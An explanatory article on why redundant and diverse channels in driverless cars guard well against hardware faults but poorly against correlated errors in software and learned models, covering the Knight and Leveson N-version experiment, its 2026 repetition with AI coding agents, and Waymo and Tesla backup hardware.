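# Redundancy and diversity in driverless vehicles, and why they do not protect against the errors of learned models

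## What can fail in a driverless car, and how a second channel helps

A driverless car does all the driving by computer, and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. By late 2026 such cars carry the public in several American cities. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Tesla opened public rides in its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

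Engineers protect driverless cars much as they protect aircraft and power stations, by installing more than one of anything that must not fail. This works well when parts break. It protects much less well when every part functions as built but the software misjudges the scene, because two supposedly separate systems are then more likely to go wrong at the same time.

### From sensor data to steering and braking

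A driverless car senses its surroundings with three kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and detail, so only their images show whether a traffic light is red. Lidar measures distance with laser light and produces a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. Radar does something similar with radio waves, which pass through rain and fog better than light does. It also measures the speed of objects and works in darkness. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Punto Informatico's *Waymo migliora la guida autonoma dei robotaxi*.

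*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classic way of turning sensor data into driving as a series of separate programs, each passing its result to the next. Localisation compares the data with a stored map to find the car's exact position. Perception identifies the vehicles, people and drivable road around it. Prediction estimates where those vehicles and people will be over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Engineers could inspect the result of each program, but they could never write rules for every rare situation that arises in a city.

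Most of that line now consists of learned models. A learned model is a program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than written rules. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced every step from camera image to steering and pedals with a single network. Waymo uses three large learned parts, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One merges camera, lidar and radar data into a picture of the objects nearby. Another, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle next to a lane that is physically clear. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path.

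Waymo trains the three parts together, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that its system differs less from Tesla's than either company's admirers believe. Waymo adds a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. According to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), that layer is also based on AI. Conventional software still handles tasks around the models, such as the orchestration, data movement and logging that Waymo mentions in *A look under our trunk* (2026). All of this software depends on ordinary hardware: chips, wiring, a power supply, and the motors that turn the wheels and press the brakes.

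### One missed pedestrian, three causes

Suppose a person in a dark coat steps off the kerb on an unlit road, and the car does not brake.

A dead camera is a *random hardware fault*, a physical defect or upset that affects one part at an unpredictable moment. Other examples are a worn contact and a flipped memory bit. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of faults in outward-facing sensors, traces camera hardware faults to causes such as lens damage and dead pixels. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctioning electronics, divides such an event into stages. The dead camera is the fault, the black picture it produces is an error, and the car not braking when it should is the failure. A backup can act before the error becomes a failure.

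A camera with sound hardware can also fail because of a programming mistake. Its image signal processor reconstructs colours and combines information to keep both bright and dark areas visible. A bug in that code might turn the darkest part of the picture black whenever oncoming headlights pass a certain brightness. Every car with that software version would then miss a pedestrian in that area under the same headlights. This is a *systematic fault*, a mistake in design, code or manufacture that is present in every copy and appears whenever its conditions occur. Replacing the camera would not fix it, since the new one runs the same code.

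The network can also miss a person in the dark when the hardware works, the code is correct, the picture is good and the network runs as trained. If the training data held too few people who looked like this one, the network may treat the person as background. Engineers call this a *functional insufficiency*, meaning that the function as designed or trained cannot handle the situation and so creates a hazard. A different standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. Darkness here is a *triggering condition*, a circumstance that brings out the insufficiency, rather than a fault.

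A bystander could not tell these cases apart. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road. It gives the opposite example, in which a memory-addressing bug, a flipped bit or a learned model's classification error can each make a car brake for no reason. Werling and colleagues see no need to separate these causes when judging how dangerous the behaviour is.

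A programmer who finds a bug can remove it, but a learned model has an error rate, which is harder to fix. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement that the car detect any pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre along the road. No current perception system meets it with certainty, and intensive testing will always find violations. Better training makes violations rarer, but it never shows that the car will be safe with the next combination of coat, posture and lighting.

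### What counts as a second channel

*Redundancy* means having more than one component able to do the same job, so that the car can keep working if one fails. A *channel* is one complete path from input to output that could do the job on its own. Counting channels gives fewer backups than counting parts, because two cameras that feed one network form only one channel. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) point out in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that when one network fuses all the sensors, engineers can test it only as a single block, whereas separate networks for separate sensors might back each other up if their errors are unrelated.

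Sensors of different kinds also overlap only in part, which *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) calls incomplete redundancy. If the camera fails, lidar can still detect the outline of a pedestrian but not the colour of a traffic light.

An identical spare works well for the dead camera, because both cameras are very unlikely to fail in the same minute unless something they share, such as a power cable, disables them. It does not help with the headlight bug, because the spare runs the same code and so produces the same black patch when given the same headlights. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one shared cause defeats two or more channels. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, cite the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems of the same design as the primary ones failed in the same way.

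The usual countermeasure is *diversity*, which means making the redundant components differ in design, supplier, method or physical principle, so that one cause is less likely to defeat them all. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) collects ways of doing this at each stage of driving. For example, a car can reconstruct a scene from lidar or from paired cameras, and confirm a traffic light by radio signal from the roadside as well as by camera. Diversity also creates awkward decisions about which channel to trust. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a self-driving golf cart that measured distance with both a stereo camera and lidar. Majority voting cannot settle a disagreement between two channels, so the design gave more trust to the lidar and used the camera as a check.

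Functional insufficiency is the hardest problem for a second channel to handle. Another network, trained on different images, may detect the person in the dark coat, or it may miss them too, because any camera captures little contrast between a dark shape and a dark road. A standby channel that waits for a fault signal also does little here, because no fault has occurred to trigger the signal.

### Why the car cannot just switch off

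Many machines are *fail-safe*, meaning that they move to a harmless state, often off, when something goes wrong. Driver assistance can work this way because a person is there to keep driving. Werling and colleagues explain that engineers cap the steering force of a lane-keeping aid so that the driver can correct even a badly wrong command by hand, and that they leave the smaller errors to the driver.

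That reasoning holds up to Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, which runs from 0 to 5. From Level 3 the driver may attend to something else, and in a Level 4 robotaxi the passengers take no part in the driving. A car that shuts down at 60 km/h travels nearly 17 metres in the next second with nobody steering. The Cybercab is the extreme case because its steering and brakes both work "by wire", through electronic commands to motors, with no hydraulic brake lines, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

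Such a car has to be *fail-operational*, meaning that after a fault it can keep driving safely for long enough to complete a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a safe stop. In the traffic-jam system that Werling and colleagues use as an example, the car makes a controlled stop in its current lane if the driver ignores a request to take over or the system detects a condition in which it cannot continue. Even this simple manoeuvre needs several seconds of working perception, computing, steering, braking and electrical power. Waymo therefore splits its computer into two halves that normally share the load, and if one has a fault the other takes over. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the car also needs redundant sensors and power supplies, and different algorithms that check each other.

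### The arithmetic of two channels

A car that brakes when either of its two channels detects a pedestrian fails only when both miss. If each channel misses with probability *p* and the misses are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, the probability that both miss is *p*². When *p* is 1 in 10,000, *p*² is 1 in 100 million.

Independent channels are attractive partly because they reduce the amount of testing needed. Werling and colleagues consider a car with camera, lidar and radar that brakes when two of the three detect a pedestrian. In a sample of 1,000 encounters, the camera misses no pedestrians, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. If the sensors fail independently, the combined system fails in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Testing the car only as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss to support the same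 figure, a hundred times as many. Werling and colleagues assume independence because the sensors work on different physical principles, and they offer this only as a first analysis.

Now let the errors coincide more often than chance allows. The *error correlation* ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures this: it is 0 for independent channels and 1 for channels that always fail together. Gottschalk and colleagues derive its effect in a few lines. The covariance of the two failures is the probability that both fail, minus *p*². The correlation is that covariance divided by *p*(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives a joint probability of ρ*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², and since *p* is very small, 1 − *p* is practically 1:

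probability that both fail ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²

With *p* = 1 in 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, the first term is 1 in a million and the second is 1 in 100 million, so the pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if the channels were independent. Once the first channel has missed the pedestrian, the second has about a 1 in 100 chance of missing too, instead of 1 in 10,000.

| Error correlation ρ | Both channels fail | Improvement over one channel |
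|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 1 million | about 100 times |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 20,000 | about 2 times |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | none |

Two channels can have correlated misses without sharing a defect, because the same scenes can be hard for both. Suppose one encounter in 100 is hard, such as meeting someone in a dark coat on an unlit road, and each channel misses 1 in 100 of the hard encounters and none of the rest. Each channel then misses 1 in 10,000 encounters overall. Even if their misses are independent within the hard encounters, both channels miss 1 in a million, which corresponds to a correlation ρ of almost exactly 0.01. That correlation is small, but it means both channels miss together 100 times as often as they would if their misses were independent across all encounters.

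As long as ρ is much larger than *p*, the *p*² term hardly matters. Making each channel ten times better then makes the pair only ten times better, instead of the hundred times better it would be if the channels were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that redundancy delivers its full saving in test data only if ρ is about as small as *p*, and they remark that correlations as low as 0.01 are "rarely found in nature". Showing that ρ is as small as *p* also takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly, which redundancy was meant to avoid. In the three-sensor example, a correlation of 0.01 between each pair would multiply the estimated failure rate by three to six. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) therefore allows developers to set a separate test target for each channel only if they first verify that the channels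 are independent or build the dependence into their statistics.

The following cases test whether ρ is small for hardware, human-written software and learned models, starting with human-written software.

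## The Knight and Leveson experiment: do separately written programs fail independently?

A backup protects against bugs only if it is a differently written program. The fullest form of this idea is *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. N teams write complete programs from the same specification without talking to one another. The computer runs all the programs on the same input, and a voter passes on the answer that most of them give. With three versions, the voter's output is correct whatever mistake one program makes, provided the other two get that input right.

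If three versions of a program each fail on 1 input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, a majority vote among them would fail on only about 3 inputs in 100 million. Supporters made ambitious proposals based on such figures. Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, suggested that voting could produce a highly reliable system from versions that had not gone through the usual testing. Others proposed testing two programs by running both on huge numbers of inputs and treating every answer they agreed on as correct. Another suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

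Some systems were already running separately written programs by the mid-1980s. Two different programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the results disagreed. Both designs only had to detect a failure, because pilots had backup procedures and a train could wait. A driverless car in traffic also has to determine which program is right.

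### Twenty-seven programs for one task

All of these hopes depended on the versions failing independently, and nobody had designed an experiment to test that. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, ran one in 1984 and published the full results in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes 27 programs written by 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine. All were final-year undergraduates or graduate students. Most had worked with computers for only a few months, though two had more than five years of experience.

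The task came from an aerospace company. A program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers according to rules also given in the input. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no values, the last of which is the launch decision. Knight and Leveson counted a run as a failure if the program crashed or if any of the 241 values differed from the output of a "gold" program that had passed several million tests.

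To keep the versions separate, Knight and Leveson let the students consult textbooks but not each other, and had them send questions about the specification by email. Earlier researchers had used the specification and exposed its ambiguities, so Knight and Leveson could rewrite it beforehand. They gave every student the same function for comparing decimal numbers, because without it harmless rounding differences would have looked like failures. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each student, because a single set would have filtered out mistakes the programs had in common.

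The 27 accepted programs then ran on the same one million random inputs. They were good programs. Six never failed, another 17 failed on fewer than one input in 1,000, and the worst failed on 9,656, just under 1%. On average, a program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000.

Independent programs sometimes fail on the same input by chance, so Knight and Leveson worked out how often to expect this. From the failure rate of each of the 27 versions, they calculated the probability that none fails on a given input and the probability that exactly one does, then subtracted both from one to get the probability that two or more fail. This gives about 127 expected cases in a million inputs. They counted 1,255, roughly ten times as many. The excess was 100.51 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. In two of the cases, eight versions failed on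 the same input.

The totals do not show how much the correlation varied between pairs of programs. Version 25, from Irvine, failed on 97 of the million runs, and version 3, from Virginia, also failed on 94 of those, although it failed on only 0.23% of inputs overall. The error correlation ρ for this pair is about 0.2. Other pairs had no failures in common. Version 24, for example, failed 260 times but never on the same input as any Virginia program.

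Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the code, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One common mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by calculating the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the surrounding code differed, but the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Even the student with the most practice in real-time programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

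### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained at NASA, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), why separately written programs should be expected to fail together even if the teams have no influence on each other.

Take one input, *x*, and imagine giving the specification to a very large number of programmers. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of them whose programs get *x* wrong. A version chosen at random fails on *x* with probability θ(*x*). A second version chosen separately also fails with probability θ(*x*), and because nothing connects the two teams, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². The overall failure rates are the averages of these quantities over all the inputs that occur in use:

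probability that one version fails = average of θ

probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The programs would fail independently only if the second line equaled (average of θ)², which requires the variance to be zero, meaning that every input is equally hard. Any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more likely.

The pedestrian in the dark coat was an example of this, with 1% of encounters hard for both channels. Suppose that 1% of inputs are also hard for programmers, and that a tenth of programmers get each hard input wrong. One version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two versions both fail on 1 in 10,000 (ρ is about 0.1), compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three versions fails on 2.8% of the hard inputs, or 28 inputs in 100,000. That is less than four times better than a single version, whereas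 with independent failures it would be more than 300 times better.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they assumed a plausible one. In their example, every programmer handles almost 99% of inputs correctly, and a tenth of programmers fail on the hardest inputs. A vote among five versions then reduces failures by a factor of about 100, while the independence formula predicts a factor of more than 100,000. A designer would need 17 versions instead of five to get below one failure in a billion.

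Voting can also make matters worse. If 60% of programmers would get a particular input wrong, a majority vote will probably be wrong too, and adding versions makes a wrong result more likely. On such inputs, a single version is more likely to be right than a vote among 21.

The result is an average over many pairs of versions. Two particular programs may well fail on entirely separate inputs, as version 24 and the Virginia programs did. But a designer who commissions two programs does not know in advance whether they will fail on the same inputs.

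### Making the teams work differently

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the teams come from the same pool and choose their own methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) considers what happens when teams are required to use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, so an input that causes many users of method A to fail may be easy for users of method B. The probability that both versions fail is the product of the two failure rates plus the *covariance* of the two difficulties, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Unlike the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model, this covariance can be negative, so versions built with forced diversity can in principle fail together less often than independent ones would.

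Suppose, as in the previous example, that each method has its own 1% of hard inputs and that a tenth of programmers fail on each. If the two sets of hard inputs are identical, both versions fail on 1 input in 10,000. If half of the hard inputs are shared, both fail on 1 in 20,000. The figure falls to 1 in a million, the rate for independent failures, only when 1% of the inputs hard for A are also hard for B, which is the overlap expected if the two sets were chosen at random. With less overlap, the versions fail together less often than independent versions would, and with no overlap they never fail together. Littlewood reached the same conclusion for redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

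In practice, it is hard to find methods with weak spots in different places. Requiring different programming languages is easy, but it does not change the geometry of the interceptor problem. Using subsystems with different inputs and physical principles is a stronger measure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the example of aircraft instruments that estimate speed or altitude in different ways. Driverless cars use both cameras and lidar for the same reason.

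### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment in a series of papers. Their main complaint was that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual class exercise, and that a disciplined process with strict rules for specification, communication and testing would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They offered as evidence a UCLA experiment in which six teams each wrote a flight control program in a different language. The 82 faults removed from those programs before acceptance included only one identical pair.

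In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment. They accepted that the comparison might be unfair, because the UCLA test cases could have been chosen for difficulty. They explained that the 200 acceptance cases were a filter for entry to the experiment, and that the students had already done their own testing. Joseph had also objected that a system should count as failed only if a majority of its programs give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it produces no answer when one is needed.

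Two of their answers matter more. First, the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults, but voting depends on whether programs fail on the same input. Four of the 27 students in the Knight and Leveson experiment made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is unsafe because of rounding, yet it caused coincident failures on only eight inputs. Faults in unrelated parts of two programs could also make both fail on the same input. Second, the UCLA papers reported no failure rates, so nobody could tell whether those programs failed independently.

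The 64-page UCLA specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, while Knight and Leveson's six-page specification prescribed none. Knight and Leveson argued that programs written to a design as detailed as UCLA's hardly count as diverse.

The reply is convincing about independence, but it does not settle whether a stricter process would reduce shared faults. Neither side had compared two processes on the same task, as Knight and Leveson acknowledged. The UCLA results are weak evidence that testing removes individual mistakes more readily than shared ones. Testing after acceptance exposed five more faults, including one identical pair, while the 82 faults found earlier also included only one such pair. These numbers are tiny, but the pattern is what we would expect if testers overlooked the same cases as programmers.

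The strongest support for Knight and Leveson's result came from a larger study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. NASA and its partners ran 20 programs, written at four universities with a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs, and the failures were again not independent. Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team.

Students wrote all of these programs, and the interceptor programs were at most about a thousand lines long. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. They said that the reliability of N-version programming may be lower than independence predicts, but they did not say that the method never works.

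### How much a second program gains

Voting among diverse programs still produced fewer failures than running a single program. Knight and Leveson's versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, while majority votes among three of them failed on about 4 in 100,000, nearly 20 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the votes would have failed on about 1 input in a million. NASA's programs were less reliable, failing on 6 inputs in 1,000, and voting made failures 30 times rarer, compared with perhaps 55 times if the programs had failed independently. Correlation therefore removed far more of the potential gain for the more reliable programs, as the formula ρ*p* + *p*² predicts.

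Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) later found a gain in the same range when they assessed diversity for self-driving vehicles in the project *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS). They combined Knight's data with results from a programming competition with many thousands of entrants. On average, adding a diverse program reduced the probability of failure by a factor of 10 to 100. They advise developers never to assume independence and to estimate the correlation between failures from experiments where they can.

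Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 46,000 demands without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that a safety system fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Civil aviation expects catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at failure rates that low.

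Manufacturers have disagreed about whether the gain in reliability is worth the cost. Airbus used diverse programs in the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against them for the 777, because keeping teams apart restricts the conversations between programmers and system engineers that catch errors in the requirements. As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure traced to a design fault in diverse software. They called this only weak evidence for diversity, since spending the same money on one program might have made it just as reliable.

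Identical copies of a program can also sometimes survive a bug if their inputs differ slightly. Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, ran two copies of its software loosely in step, which protected users from 82% of the failures that software caused. Many bugs appear only in a rare combination of circumstances, which the second computer did not share. The method is unreliable against other bugs. When Ammann and Knight retried failed inputs on the interceptor programs with slight changes, the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99% depending on the fault.

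### The same experiment with AI programmers

N-version programming was long confined mostly to safety-critical systems because writing everything several times was expensive (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026), but AI has now made extra programs cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with AI coding agents in place of students, giving the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language (Pascal, Python or Rust). Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases and were then tested on a million random inputs.

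| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one version | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of a vote among three | about 40 | 131 |

The AI programs were individually better than the students', but three of them voting together failed about three times as often as three student programs. A shared mistake explains most of this. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in different languages and in programs by agents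 from different companies. Eighteen of the 48 versions failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, largely on the same inputs. If 18 of 48 versions share a mistake, about 31% of possible trios contain at least two of them, so voting is only slightly better than using a single version, which has a 37.5% chance of having the mistake.

Ron and colleagues also trace some failures to an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles, although Knight and Leveson had believed it was free of such problems.

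They nevertheless call their results the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with agents is useful. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of trios had no failures, compared with 56% of single versions. Much of the drop in the average comes from one bad program, which any two sound programs outvote. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures in the experiment, and without it the average single version failed about 173 times. Voting among these agents protects well against an unusually poor version but only weakly against a mistake that many versions share.

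*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, using 224 programming-contest problems and 12 language models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. On average, a single program was fully correct 88% of the time, a vote among three programs 90%, and a vote among five 91%. That was less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have given.

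Their comparisons also show which kinds of forced diversity help. Three programs from the same model captured 27% of the available gain, and programs from different models captured 44%. Changing the programming language mattered less, and changing the wording of the instructions hardly mattered. The programs failed together even more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest size the problem allowed. On one problem, most of the 34 faulty programs contained the same error in reasoning, even though they failed in 16 different patterns.

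No combination did better than the best model alone. The strongest pair of models was correct on 97% of problems when they voted, and the better of the two was correct on 98% by itself.

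## The backup computers, brakes and steering of a robotaxi

A robotaxi carries a second copy of nearly every part it needs for a safe stop, because physical parts mostly fail independently. A solder joint cracks or a motor burns out because of that part's own history, so an identical spare usually still works. By contrast, separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for every programmer.

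### What Waymo doubles

Waymo (2020) listed these parts in a safety report on the Chrysler Pacifica minivans it then used.

| Function | What the car carries | If the main part fails |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A main computer, and a secondary one that always runs in the background | The secondary computer brings the car to a safe stop |
| Braking | Two full braking systems | Either can stop the car |
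| Steering | Two drive motors with separate controllers and power supplies | Either can steer |
| Power | Two independent sources for the critical driving systems | Critical functions keep running |
| Position sensing | Two inertial units, which track the car's motion and check each other | Either can take over |
| Control messages | Duplicate paths on separate CAN buses, the wiring that carries commands between a car's computers | The car can still pull over |
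| Collision avoidance | Independent systems that scan the road just ahead and behind | They slow or stop the car |

Waymo's website still gives the same list, except for the duplicated wiring. The sixth-generation cars have fewer sensors but keep the backup steering and braking, according to Automotive Dive.

A spare counts as a second channel only if it is separate along the whole path. Two steering motors on one battery would both stop if that battery failed, so each motor has its own controller and power supply. The backups in the table take over when something breaks, and collision avoidance is the only one that also acts when the main system is intact but has not responded to a person or vehicle in the car's path.

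In Waymo's older design, the secondary computer stood by as a backup. In the design that Waymo described in August 2026, the two halves of the computer share the work. Sharing uses all the hardware and exposes *latent faults*, which are faults in a spare that stay hidden until the car needs it. A half that works all day cannot stay broken for weeks without anyone finding out. However, if one half fails, the other must suddenly manage alone. A safe stop needs less computing than a full trip, but Waymo has not published which tasks the surviving half drops.

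### Losing the main computer at speed

Suppose an older Waymo car is driving at 75 mph (120 km/h) on a freeway when a voltage regulator burns out and the main computer shuts down.

The car first has to detect that a computer has failed. Waymo's system runs thousands of checks for faults every second. The company does not describe them individually, but the standard device for detecting a failed computer is a *watchdog*, a timer that a healthy computer must keep resetting. If the resets stop, the timer runs out and raises an alarm. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer, 2022) describes designs in which every processing unit has its own watchdog and its own power supply, so that a fault that stops the unit does not also disable the alarm.

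A robotaxi has little time to recover from a fault. Engineers call the period between a fault and the moment it becomes dangerous the *fault-tolerant time interval*. *Diverse Redundancy & Testability*, a 2021 talk by Saxena, an NVIDIA engineer, puts it at 100 milliseconds, or three camera frames at 30 frames a second. At 75 mph the car travels 11 feet (a little over three metres) in that time. A lone computer would have to detect its own fault and recover within the same interval, which rules out a restart. The car that won the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars on a closed air base, could recover from many faults by itself, but Julitz and colleagues note that it sometimes took up to ten minutes.

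The secondary computer is already running, so it can take over without starting up. It draws on the other power source and sends its commands over a separate CAN bus to brakes and steering that were not affected by the burnt-out regulator. It then chooses a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to Waymo, the choice depends on the type of road, the traffic and the extent of the failure, and the car may pull over or simply come to a safe stop.

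A spare computer that is already running can take over sooner than one that is brought in only after a fault. Stoffel (2025), in *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the second arrangement on a test bench and in a heavy truck. It is cheaper because the third computer does not have to do the full job all the time. Two computers run the same driving software, and voters compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from each computer's results. If the hashes differ, the third computer repeats the calculation to show which of the two is faulty, and then replaces it. In the worst case, handling the fault took 3.2 seconds, in which a truck at 90 km/h covers 80 metres.

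### Two cores in lockstep

A computer that has stopped working is relatively easy to detect, but one that keeps sending commands, some of them wrong, is a harder problem. For example, one flipped bit can turn a steering angle of 3 degrees into 35, because the two numbers differ by a single digit in binary.

The usual protection for the processors that issue such commands is *lockstep*. Two cores, the parts of a processor that carry out instructions, run the same instructions on the same inputs. A small circuit, the comparator, checks their outputs against each other at every clock cycle. If one core produces 3 and the other 35, the comparator raises a fault before the command reaches the steering motor.

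The comparator cannot determine which core is right, so the pair has to reset or stop sending output. To keep working after a mismatch, the system needs either a third core and a majority vote or a second pair of cores elsewhere. Julitz and colleagues describe both. In their dual fail-safe design, each of two separate control units checks itself by comparing the outputs of two processors. If one unit stops sending output, the other takes over, but from then on the car can only fail safe, because no backup remains.

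They also calculated how long various combinations of sensors and processors would survive without repair. Designs that need only one working part of each kind lasted longest, but they provide no way to check the answers. A design that needed two of three sensors and two of three processors did worse over much of its life than a single sensor and processor, because two-of-three redundancy improves the odds only while each unit has a better than even chance of still working. This matters for a space probe but hardly for a taxi that returns to a depot every day. If each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing before the next service, two or more of three will fail only about 3 times in a million.

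Lockstep cores usually sit on one chip and share a clock and a power supply, so a brief dip in voltage reaches both at the same moment. If both are executing the same instruction, both may produce the same wrong number, and the comparator will not detect the error. Chip designers therefore run one core slightly behind the other, typically by a couple of clock cycles, and delay the leading core's output by the same amount before the comparison. A voltage dip then reaches the cores at different points in the program and is very unlikely to corrupt both in the same way. Designers also place the cores some distance apart and often rotate or mirror one of them, so that a particle strike or local hot spot does not damage the same circuit in both.

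### Bit flips in the chips that run the networks

Lockstep requires two of every core. That is practical for a small control processor, but less so for the accelerator, the large part of the chip that does the arithmetic for neural networks. The accelerator's memory usually relies on *error-correcting codes* instead. The chip stores a few extra bits with each block of data and uses them to find a flipped bit and usually restore it.

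Saxena reports that NVIDIA exposed its chips to neutron beams at laboratories in the United States and Britain until they had received a dose equal to 2,000 years of natural radiation. With error correction off, networks that detect objects often gave wrong results without warning. Networks that only classify an image were much less sensitive, probably because a small numerical change seldom alters the choice of a single label but can easily move or remove one of many detected objects. With error correction on for both main memory and on-chip memory, the beam caused no silent errors.

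Such bit flips are common enough to matter. Saxena gives a rate, before any protection, of tens of thousands per billion hours of operation. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026) puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 vehicles. A fleet of that size, driving 15 hours a day with one such chip in each car, would have between one flip every two days and several a day.

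Permanent defects are about a hundred times rarer, but error correction misses some of them because they can occur in the arithmetic circuits rather than the memory. When NVIDIA simulated permanent faults in the stored weights, the numbers a network learns in training, more than 60% of the faults changed the detector's output, compared with less than 1.8% of faults in the input images. Saxena proposes testing the circuits whenever the car starts or shuts down, and at short intervals during the drive.

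How much a standby computer helps depends on how many of the main computer's faults these checks catch. Saxena takes a computer that fails 200 times per billion hours and adds an identical standby. If the checks catch 99% of the main computer's faults, the pair fails about 2 times per billion hours. If they catch 97%, it fails 6 times, and if they catch 90%, 20 times. Nearly all the remaining failures in each case are faults that the checks missed, so the main computer kept driving with wrong results while a working standby sat idle. Having a separate checker compare the outputs of two full systems removes most of this dependence, because a fault then shows up as a disagreement even if the faulty system has passed its own tests.

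### Tesla's two-chip computer

Tesla built this kind of comparison into the computer it introduced in 2019. It designed its own chip partly to make it cheap enough to fit two, according to Cadence. The two identical chips sat on one board behind the glove compartment. Each had its own memory, storage and power supply, VentureBeat reported, and started its own operating system.

According to EVBite's *Tesla Autonomy Day Recap*, both chips calculated what the car should do next. The car acted only if the two plans matched; otherwise, it did nothing and tried again. Half the cameras ran on one power supply and half on the other. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that "any part of this could fail and the car keeps driving".

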